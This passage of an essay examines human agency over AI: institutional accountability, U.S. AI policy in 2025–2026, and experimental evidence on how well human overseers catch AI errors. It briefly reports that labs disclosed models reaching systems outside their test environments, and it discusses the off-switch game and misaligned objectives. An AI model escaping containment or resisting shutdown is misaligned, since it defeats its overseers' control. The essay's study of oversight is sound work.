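The Air France case partly supports this view. In 2023 the lower court found that the companies had made mistakes, but acquitted them because it could not establish that the mistakes had caused the crash. The companies were later convicted, almost 17 years after the accident, and each was fined €225,000. This was the legal maximum, but it equals only a few minutes of revenue. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal also supports this view. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly using a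 risk model, and the staff who reviewed the model's high-risk cases had no information about why it had selected them. A parliamentary committee blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the courts. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, and the same prime minister led the next government.

But these cases show that institutions answer badly for harm when nobody has decided in advance who is responsible for what. Blaming the pilots or the caseworkers would have been quicker, but it would have left the training and the risk model unchanged. A person's responsibility also does not shrink because others share it. If two people push a car off a cliff together, for example, each is fully to blame.

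An agency can therefore assign each decision to a named person before anything goes wrong. One official signs for the purchase and the evidence behind it, another for the threshold at which the software flags a claim, another for the quota, and another for how quickly and how often appeals succeed. Each answers for something they control, so it is also more likely that somebody meets the tracing condition. The law can make it easier for outsiders who are harmed to recover money from organisations. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that contracts and the distance between developers and victims now protect companies from paying, and proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to those outside it.

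The institutional view doesn't excuse operators altogether, since a person can be answerable for a mistake that others made likely. The French judge went further than the view requires in saying that nothing could be held against the pilots.

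## U.S. policy since 2025: agency as freedom to build and adopt

Reformers such as Ben Green want government agencies to prove that an AI system is worth having before they adopt it. The second Trump administration worries more about governments delaying or forbidding AI. Its policy implies an account of human agency, although the administration doesn't present it as one. On this account, AI serves people when they are free to build and use it, existing law deals with the harms, and elected national governments set the limits.

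### The case for adoption

Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025, makes it U.S. policy to sustain and enhance "global AI dominance" in order to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" (Federal Register, 2025). Dominance is a means and flourishing is one of three ends, which fits the idea that AI has value only through its benefits. But the order does not define flourishing or rank it above the other two aims, whereas the 2023 joint definition made well-being the ultimate aim.

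Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set out the reasoning behind this policy in a New Delhi speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He compared AI with nuclear power, whose potential he thinks the world left unrealised for decades. He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also thinks central control in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control". But he called safeguards necessary to earn the public's trust, and he favours updating existing rules for each sector over writing a general AI law.

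The claimant whose benefits stop after software flags her case shows why this view has some force. She may not be able to afford a lawyer, but if she is free to use a chatbot, she can ask what the office's letter means, which rule it relies on and what evidence would answer it, and have a draft appeal the same evening. The advice may be wrong, but a law that made developers get a licence before their chatbots could discuss benefits would take away help she has now to give her protection she might not want.

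Ordinary law has also helped people harmed by AI more than one might expect. The passenger who took Air Canada to court over its chatbot relied on the law of negligent misrepresentation, and the Houston teachers relied on their constitutional right to due process, so neither case needed an AI statute. The administration likewise relies on existing law to fight crime. Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, directs prosecutors to prioritise AI-assisted cybercrime under existing statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order also directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme for companies to disclose their models, but it does not require a licence.

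The White House generalised the idea in a legislative framework it sent to Congress in March 2026. Fox News' *White House unveils its first national AI framework* quotes the framework's principle that states should not unduly burden the use of AI "for activity that would be lawful if performed without AI". The law would then treat an activity the same way whether or not a person used AI for it.

That principle works badly where the tool changes the scale of the activity. A police officer may lawfully notice who walks past, but software that recognises every face on every street gives the police a power no officer had. People also sue only after the harm, and only if they know about it. Robert Williams, for example, settled with Detroit more than four years after his wrongful arrest.

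### Who sets the limits

On 23 September 2026, Kratsios made this argument to the UN Security Council. MeriTalk quotes him as saying the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". Trump had begun using the word "superintelligence" for AI the day before. Kratsios supported international dialogue but not governance. He said the American people's representatives would legislate for Americans, and he told other governments to do the same for their own people.

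The argument rests on accountability. Voters can replace members of Congress who pass a bad AI law, but they can't vote out a global regulator. In terms of the working test for meaningful agency, Kratsios wants the public to set the aims through the one institution it can reliably punish. This should appeal to some of the people who trust institutions most, since they also complain about decisions that the people affected can't change.

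Elections, however, give voters a say only within their own country. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, a response to an earlier Kratsios speech, objects that sovereignty won't protect Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad creates with AI's help. At the same Security Council meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to cooperate on AI's risks and said that no single actor should dominate the technology, according to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026).

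The administration also applies its principle unevenly. In New Delhi, Kratsios said that AI governance "must be local", but the White House wants Congress to override many state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against what he called excessive state regulation. Its text in the Federal Register states that American AI companies "must be free to innovate" and singles out a law against algorithmic discrimination passed by Colorado's elected legislators.

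The White House replies that AI development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy, so no state should regulate it alone. This is a reasonable argument for a single national rule, and also the usual argument for international rules, because AI development crosses national borders too. Congress hasn't accepted the argument so far. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework*.

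### What the Action Plan offers workers

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Order 14179 called for, is mainly a strategy for winning a race against other countries. It describes workers as central to AI policy and predicts that AI will complement their work instead of replacing it. This prediction is close to the 2024 joint definition's preference for enhancing human capabilities over replacing them, but it places no duty on employers.

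The plan has more than 90 policy actions. Those for workers include teaching AI skills, retraining, and a research hub to study AI's effects on the labour market, according to Hujber. In *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce*, deputy labour secretary Keith Sonderling (2025) says he wants workers to embrace AI "as a tool" that leads to better-paid jobs and more fulfilment. The pope and Joanna Bryson also call AI a tool, but to make a point about control rather than opportunity.

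Training gives a worker power. A bookkeeper who can check an AI system's figures is harder to replace and better able to object when the figures are wrong. But the plan gives her no say in whether her employer adopts the system or what it measures. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (2025), lawyers pointed out that the plan doesn't mention discrimination, pay or other legal problems of AI at work, a departure from Biden's policy. The administration would presumably answer that existing employment law already covers discrimination and pay. Most of that law does apply when an employer uses software, but a job applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her is unlikely to invoke it.

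### From "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in non-statutory documents, including letters, websites and reports. They don't have to change earlier regulations, contracts or historical documents. A week earlier, Trump had told the UN that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Hindustan Times, which printed the order in full, describes the change as an attempt to improve AI's image at a time when 71% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll preferred stricter guardrails.

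The order renames artificial intelligence "super intelligence" but keeps the definition in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted on 1 January 2021. As reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, the statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A simple program that predicts which benefit claims are fraudulent therefore counts as super intelligence in federal usage, although most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds people at nearly everything.

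The phrase "human-defined objectives" is the closest thing in American law to the idea that people set the goals AI pursues. But it describes which systems the statute covers and doesn't require anyone to keep control of a system's goals. Read literally, it might even exclude a system that no longer pursued the objectives people gave it, which lawmakers would most want to cover. A court would probably avoid that result by looking at what the system's makers intended.

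Congress took the phrase "human-defined" from a 2019 definition of AI by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. In November 2023 the OECD replaced it with "explicit or implicit objectives", because a system can learn objectives that nobody wrote down. The EU's AI Act follows the newer wording, so only the U.S. definition specifies that humans define an AI system's objectives.

The American wording may change. Order 14434 gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence to the president and assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition. No proposal appears to have been published by early December, but Kratsios may have submitted one privately, since the order only requires him to send it to Trump. Lawyers writing on Mondaq explain that until Congress acts, the change affects terminology and not the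 scope of federal law. They expect problems later if federal terms diverge from those in state laws and international standards.

Under the order, NIST, the standards agency that published the joint definition, has renamed its programme on human-centred AI the Human-Centered Super Intelligence program. The programme's web page, NIST's *Human-Centered SI*, lists eight projects, and only the research on "Generative SI Use in the Workplace" has taken the new name. The other seven keep "AI", each under a notice that the work, or a public draft of it, came before the order. NIST has also renamed its resource centre on trustworthy AI but still abbreviates it as AIRC.

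The research itself looks much the same. NIST studies how much people trust AI systems, classifies AI uses by the human activity they support, and examines how to apply the Belmont Principles, the ethical rules for American research on human subjects, to AI studies. Under those principles, researchers should treat people as autonomous agents. This is the closest the page comes to "meaningful agency", but it protects only people who take part in experiments, not those affected by the finished systems.

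### Four layers of self-regulation

Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary two-page agreement, on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance likewise prefers working with the companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

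The companies committed to four layers of control over frontier models, the most capable ones. Each layer does something different for people outside the companies.

| Layer | Users | Affected people | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, in training and in use | Get more reliable models, with no say over what the controls aim at | Gain some protection from models that break into other people's systems | Faces less risk from cyber, biological and chemical threats |
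| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that faults are fixed | May never meet a fault that the team catches | Have no channel for reporting one | Depends on the company's own staff |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Benefit from a check on the company's claims | Gain little if the harm comes from how a customer uses the model | Gains independent evidence, but the auditor reports to the board |
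| An independent board committee that oversees the rest | Can switch to another product | Get no hearing or appeal | Knows which directors to blame |

This is a serious structure for catching dangerous models. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed cases in which models reached systems outside their test environments, and the first layer directly addresses such cases. The fourth layer helps with responsibility because it gives particular directors the reports and the job of acting on them. The structure took effect at once, whereas Congress might have needed years to pass a law requiring the same audits.

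But the accord gives nearly all the agency to the companies, which set the aims, judge the evidence and choose the remedy. A hospital patient whose doctor relies on one of these models has no part in any layer. The accord also creates no new legal duties, though a company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission. The signatories acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

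### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The administration wants people to be free to build AI and free to use it. Those freedoms conflicted when Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, sought assurances that the Pentagon, a customer, would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it can use to keep a supplier out of defence work.

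The courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Four days after the ruling, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord with Trump. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

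The government has a good argument for limiting suppliers' control over military AI. Soldiers need to know that a tool will work when they use it, and a supplier that can alter a model or refuse an update keeps some power over operations that elected officials are supposed to direct. One might say that if AI is a tool, its maker should have no more say over a lawful mission than a rifle manufacturer does. This view reverses the order of authority in Microsoft's draft code, which puts the developer first.

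The case for Anthropic also rests on freedom. A company that is free to build should be free to decide what it sells and on what terms, and a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. The Pentagon could have done so without designating Anthropic a risk. The restrictions would also have protected people who had no part in the negotiation. For example, an American whose movements the government tracks is an affected person but can't cancel the contract.

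I don't think either party should settle the matter. A company's terms of use can change with its management, and voters never approved them. The Pentagon answers to an elected president, but it would be setting limits on itself. Kratsios's own principle suggests leaving the decision to Congress, which could determine by statute whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance at home and make the rule binding on every supplier.

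### The opposition in Congress

Many in Congress want to set limits, some much stricter than Anthropic's. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, the week of the Security Council meeting, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. Companies would have to suspend work on advanced AI until a new federal department set safety requirements. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that violators could be broken up and their executives imprisoned for decades.

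The bill would let the public refuse a technology altogether, a power the accord leaves with companies. But a ban would also stop people who want to use such a system, such as a patient with a disease that no human researcher has been able to cure. It would also be hard to enforce, because officials would have to decide when a model that already beats people at many tasks beats them at most. The debate is now harder to follow because federal agencies use "super intelligence" for ordinary software, while Sanders wants to outlaw something with nearly the same name.

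Sanders plans to revive the bill in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. They will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites one exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The law firm expects pressure for rules on frontier models and workers' welfare but is unsure what can become law while Trump is president. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

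Narrower bills may have better prospects. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand safety incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would override only less strict state laws, so states could still pass stricter ones. Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

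The election complicates the administration's argument because Kratsios told the Security Council that the people's representatives should decide, and many of the newly elected ones want more regulation than he does. A president may veto their bills, since voters elected him too. But the case for national self-government doesn't favor light rules over strict ones, and it would equally support the ban if Congress passed it.

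### Where the joint definition stands

Neither the U.S. nor the EU appears to have withdrawn or replaced the definition of human-centric AI that the Trade and Technology Council released in April 2024. The council doesn't appear to have held a ministerial meeting since then.

Trump's orders don't clearly repeal the U.S.–EU definition. Order 14179 called for a review of actions taken under Biden's Order 14110 of October 2023. The definition probably falls outside that review, because the first edition of the joint list came out five months before Biden's order and the project goes back to the 2022 roadmap. Order 14434 does not change historical documents. The definition also doesn't conflict with Kratsios's rejection of global governance, because it is part of a voluntary vocabulary agreed by two governments, and he has said he favours bilateral diplomacy.

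American officials appear to have stopped relying on the joint definition. The executive orders use the statutory definition of AI, and NIST describes its human-centred programme without mentioning the joint text. The council had hoped the shared terms would inform international standards, but in February Kratsios announced a separate American initiative for industry-led standards on AI agents. In Europe, the older sentence about AI as a tool for people remains in the recitals of the AI Act, which doesn't depend on the council. American experts working on any third edition would be under orders to call its subject "human-centric SI".

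## Do human overseers catch AI's mistakes?

Laws such as Article 14 of the AI Act assume that decisions improve when a person has the power to override an AI system. That is true only if she corrects more mistakes than she adds. Her effect on accuracy is:

net gain = (error rate × share of errors caught) − (accuracy × share of correct outputs wrongly overridden)

Suppose software flags 400 benefit claims a day as fraudulent, and 10% of the flags are wrong. The official who reviews them catches 40% of the wrong flags and overrides 5% of the right ones. Each day she clears 16 of the 40 honest claimants but lets 18 of the 360 fraudulent claims through, so her review lowers accuracy from 90% to 89.5%.

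At this error rate, there are nine right flags for every wrong one, so to break even she would have to be nine times as likely to override a wrong flag as a right one. She is only eight times as likely. If the software's error rate fell to 2%, she would have to be 49 times as likely. More accurate software therefore requires a more discerning overseer, but people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

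The formula weights all errors equally, but they may not be equally bad. Many people would accept 18 undeserved payments to stop 16 honest claimants from losing their income. An overseer who slightly lowers accuracy can therefore be worth having, but a ministry can't make that argument unless it knows how many errors the overseer prevents and how many they introduce.

### Too much trust and too little

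Automation bias leads people to catch fewer errors, because they follow wrong advice or miss problems that the machine didn't report. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. When an automated aid failed to report an event, students who had the aid noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid.

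Overseers can miss mistakes without being lazy. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), an influential 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed such misses to how people divide their limited attention. The 2026 paper adds that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible.

Overseers can also distrust AI too much, which leads them to override more of its correct outputs. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment with 1,411 bank and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant did well. Some saw grades from a statistical model. Even when the model put one applicant two grades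 ahead, these participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model.

The grades influenced these professionals, who followed a discriminatory model as readily as a fair one. The discriminatory model turned a slight preference for women into a preference for men. When they overrode the fair model, they did so partly to suit their own preferences about applicants. The same person can therefore trust a model too much in some cases and too little in others, and telling overseers to be more sceptical in general would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

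Automation bias isn't universal. In an experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert.

### The evidence up to 2024

Ben Green based his conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* on years of experiments, including some of his own. In 2019 he and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict which criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw a risk score made less accurate predictions than the score alone. They also couldn't judge the score's accuracy, and seeing it led them to raise their risk predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white ones.

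Human overseers have done better in field studies than in laboratory experiments. At a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made some risk scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. The staff had spoken to the callers and could look up other records, so they had information that the score did not include. Participants in laboratory experiments usually have no more information than the machine does.

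The broadest evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combined systems. The paper reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

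| Comparison | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content such as text or images | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
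| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Teams of people and AI beat people working alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone. The teams beat both when the people were better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. They cite experiments that used the same interface and AI accuracy for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

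The results varied enormously between experiments, so these averages can't predict what will happen in a particular office. The AI systems tested are also old by now. But if the pattern holds, overseers will raise accuracy on fewer tasks as AI improves, and on fewer still if relying on AI also weakens their own skill.

### Doctors with language models

In an early medical trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians access to GPT-4. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. *AI Consilium* also cites meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with language models outperformed clinicians without them on several measures. In those meta-analyses, results differed greatly between studies, and there was a substantial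 risk that unfavourable results went unpublished.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. They then saw answers, with sources, from CORA, a system built on the language model Llama 4 Scout, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA's help led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

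Chanda and colleagues also report enough detail to assess the physicians as CORA's overseers. By their counts, CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. When CORA was wrong, the physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of 92 cases, or 34%. When it was right, they finished with a wrong answer in 67 cases, or 10%, nearly always because they had started with a wrong answer and didn't accept CORA's correction. In the formula, the gain is 4.2 points and the loss is 9.1. Letting the physicians override CORA therefore lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, even though they were much more accurate with CORA than without it.

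Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Researchers gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to work through six written cases, with the option to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, and the difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. That is a large effect for optional advice, which only about 70% of participants consulted, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

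Half of the advice in that group was deliberately flawed, a far higher share than a hospital should see. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists used an AI system that was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. In 32 observations, their accuracy fell after they saw the AI's output, and 12 of these met a strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. Harm was rare mainly because the AI made few errors. Its error rate may therefore matter more to patients than the overseer's vigilance.

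### Caseworkers and food stamps

The experiment that most resembles the benefits office is by Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food stamps but don't decide their claims. Each answered 45 difficult questions about the rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. Gosciak and colleagues wrote the suggestions in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy between 53% and 100%.

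Caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly without help. With a chatbot's suggestions, they answered 57% correctly when the suggestions were 53–73% accurate and 76% when they were 96–100% accurate. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds on the easiest questions, which caseworkers could mostly answer without help. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still got only 65%. They rejected some correct suggestions and accepted some wrong ones because they couldn't reliably tell them apart.

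More than a third of the participants failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues included them because real caseworkers are often distracted too, and the results were in the same direction without them. A live chatbot might do better because caseworkers could ask it follow-up questions, but Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that chatbot use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot.

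Results from the experiments that measured people, AI and the two together can be set side by side.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Effect of letting people override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 points |
| Dermatology questions | 71% | 87.5% | 83% | −5 points |
| Food-stamp rules, medium chatbot | 49% | 80–93% | 73% | −7 to −20 points |
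| Food-stamp rules, best chatbot | 49% | 96–100% | 76% | −20 to −24 points |

The AI helped people in every row, but people improved on the AI only in identifying birds. Most of these results suggest that an agency would make more accurate decisions if it gave the AI to staff who would otherwise work unaided, but less accurate ones if it added a reviewer to software that would otherwise decide alone.

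### Biased advice in hiring

Bias is harder for an overseer to catch than an ordinary error because it may not be visible in any single decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 online participants in the United States screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Four were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified.

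Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When simulated AI recommendations were moderately biased, at levels based on real language models, participants' choices closely matched that bias. When the recommendations for high-status jobs favoured only one group, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. Under the most severe bias, participants' choices were only about 9 to 15 percentage points less biased than the recommendations. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor often shifted towards them.

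The four candidates were equally qualified, so following the advice did not mean choosing a worse one. A participant might reasonably have used the AI as a tie-breaker. But a biased system could affect thousands of applicants this way without any reviewer making a decision that looks wrong. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that policies calling for a human in the loop don't deal with this problem. An auditor could detect the bias by comparing selection rates across all applicants.

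Professional recruiters have done better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) found that recruiters produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than those from AI alone, and that more deliberation made the outcomes fairer. Experience may explain some of the difference. Time may too, because Wilson and colleagues allowed four minutes to reflect the hurry real screeners are often in.

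### What improves oversight

Explanations, the most popular remedy, have done little on average. Vaccaro and colleagues found that they had no significant effect on combined human-AI performance. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites a study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

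An explanation helps an overseer only if wrong answers tend to come with visibly worse explanations. CORA's citations partly met this condition. The system was right 93% of the time when physicians judged that at least one citation supported its answer, and 66% when none did. The citations helped physicians accept good advice. But when CORA was wrong and a citation appeared to support it, physicians who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no citation appeared to support it. The samples are small, but sources seem to make a system more persuasive whether or not it is right.

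Displays of the AI's confidence didn't help significantly in Vaccaro and colleagues' data either. A more elaborate version worked in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of 72 physicians with AI training. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

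The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one worked. The traffic light was based on three other language models' ratings of the recommendation. Some of the error detection was therefore automated, and the physicians contributed by acting on the warning. This may be a good way to protect patients, but the trial is weak evidence that people can find an AI's mistakes by themselves.

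Older research gives more support to making people commit to a first judgement before they see the AI's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two similar techniques with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Together the techniques reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. But such techniques don't solve the problem. Every physician in the CORA study answered first, and they still switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 17 of the 48 cases where that was possible. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer immediately, so it doesn't show how much answering first helped.

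Every participant in the Pakistan trial had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show that training is useless. An untrained group might have lost more than 14 points. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for more specific help than a course on AI. They wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Without feedback, an official who wrongly clears a fraudulent claim may never find out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases in which the system is known to be wrong, and ensuring that an override doesn't hurt their careers where managers measure throughput. Both ideas are sensible, but they are advice rather than findings.

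Seeded errors, which a ministry could plant among its flags to test reviewers, could also provide this feedback. Airport security already does something similar by adding fake images of weapons to luggage X-rays. No published trial appears to have tested whether seeded errors make people better overseers of current AI models. At 72 seconds a case, reviewing 20 planted flags a day would take the official 24 minutes. The office would also need to recheck a sample of her overrides to learn how many were mistaken.

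It might be better to give the person and the AI separate parts of the task. In nearly all the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, both made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers. Only three experiments divided the task in advance. These showed an average gain of 0.22 over the better of the person or the AI working alone, though with so few results it could be due to chance. In the benefits office, the software could check whether a claimant's records match while the official calls her about anything they don't explain. The official would then add information to the decision, as the hotline staff in Pennsylvania could.

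### Dignity, legitimacy and appeal

A defender of oversight can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. A claimant may think that a person should consider her case before the state takes her income away, even if software would be right slightly more often. She may also find an adverse decision easier to accept from someone who can explain it and answer questions. European law gives this some support. According to *Better together*, the EU's Court of Justice has held that meaningful human intervention in automated decisions contributed to their fairness.

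Dignity is a good reason to involve people, and none of these experiments counts against it. But it doesn't justify every form of involvement. An official who spends 72 seconds on a file and never speaks to the claimant gives her very little consideration. If dignity is the aim, the ministry should provide a hearing with enough time and judge the official by whether claimants got to explain themselves.

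Legitimacy also depends partly on accuracy. People may accept a decision because they believe the reviewer would have caught a mistake. If she catches 40% of mistakes and the ministry has never told them so, they are accepting it because of a false belief. A claimant who knew the figures might still prefer a human reviewer, and that informed preference would be a much better reason to have one.

Appeals are different because the claimant can supply evidence that neither the software nor the official had, such as a letter from her employer. An appeal can therefore improve accuracy as well as give her a say. But the person hearing it must be willing to disagree with the software. An agency could test this by sending a sample of appeals to officials who can't see the software's recommendation.

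### What the evidence means for the four views

These results have limited bearing on the tool view, which is mainly about the power to refuse or shut down a system, because none of the experiments tested that power. But they do weaken one argument for the off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, a machine does better by waiting for a person only if that person judges its plan correctly more often than the plan is good. CORA was right 87.5% of the time and its physicians finished with the right answer 82.6% of the time, so accuracy alone gives no reason for CORA to wait. People who want AI to stay subordinate need to rely on other reasons, such as the risk that a system has the wrong objective. The hiring experiment suggests that people reviewing single outputs may not notice a wrong objective either, so someone has to check the objective directly.

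These findings most weaken the view that an accountable person must be in control, at least in the version where one official checks every output. The physicians in Pakistan had training, about 12 minutes per case and freedom to ignore the AI, and planted errors still misled them. It would be hard to justify blaming an official with 72 seconds for missing similar errors. The tracing condition is still tenable, since it can apply to the official's manager instead. If tests with planted errors show that reviewers catch 40% of wrong flags, the manager can no longer claim to have thought they caught them all. Supervising AI agents could be even harder, since a reviewer may see only the result of many steps.

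The findings are more encouraging for people who think agency depends on institutions. The factors that mattered most were the AI's error rate, whether people were better than the AI at the task, and how the organisation divided the work. Overseers rarely control any of these. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from Gaudeul and colleagues' study that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. The caseworker experiment took 125 people and about three months, which also shows that Green's demand for evidence before adoption is practical. But the fact that individual review often fails doesn't show that audits or public hearings work. Researchers have tested those much less, and an institution can have its own version of automation bias if its auditors rely on the vendor's figures.

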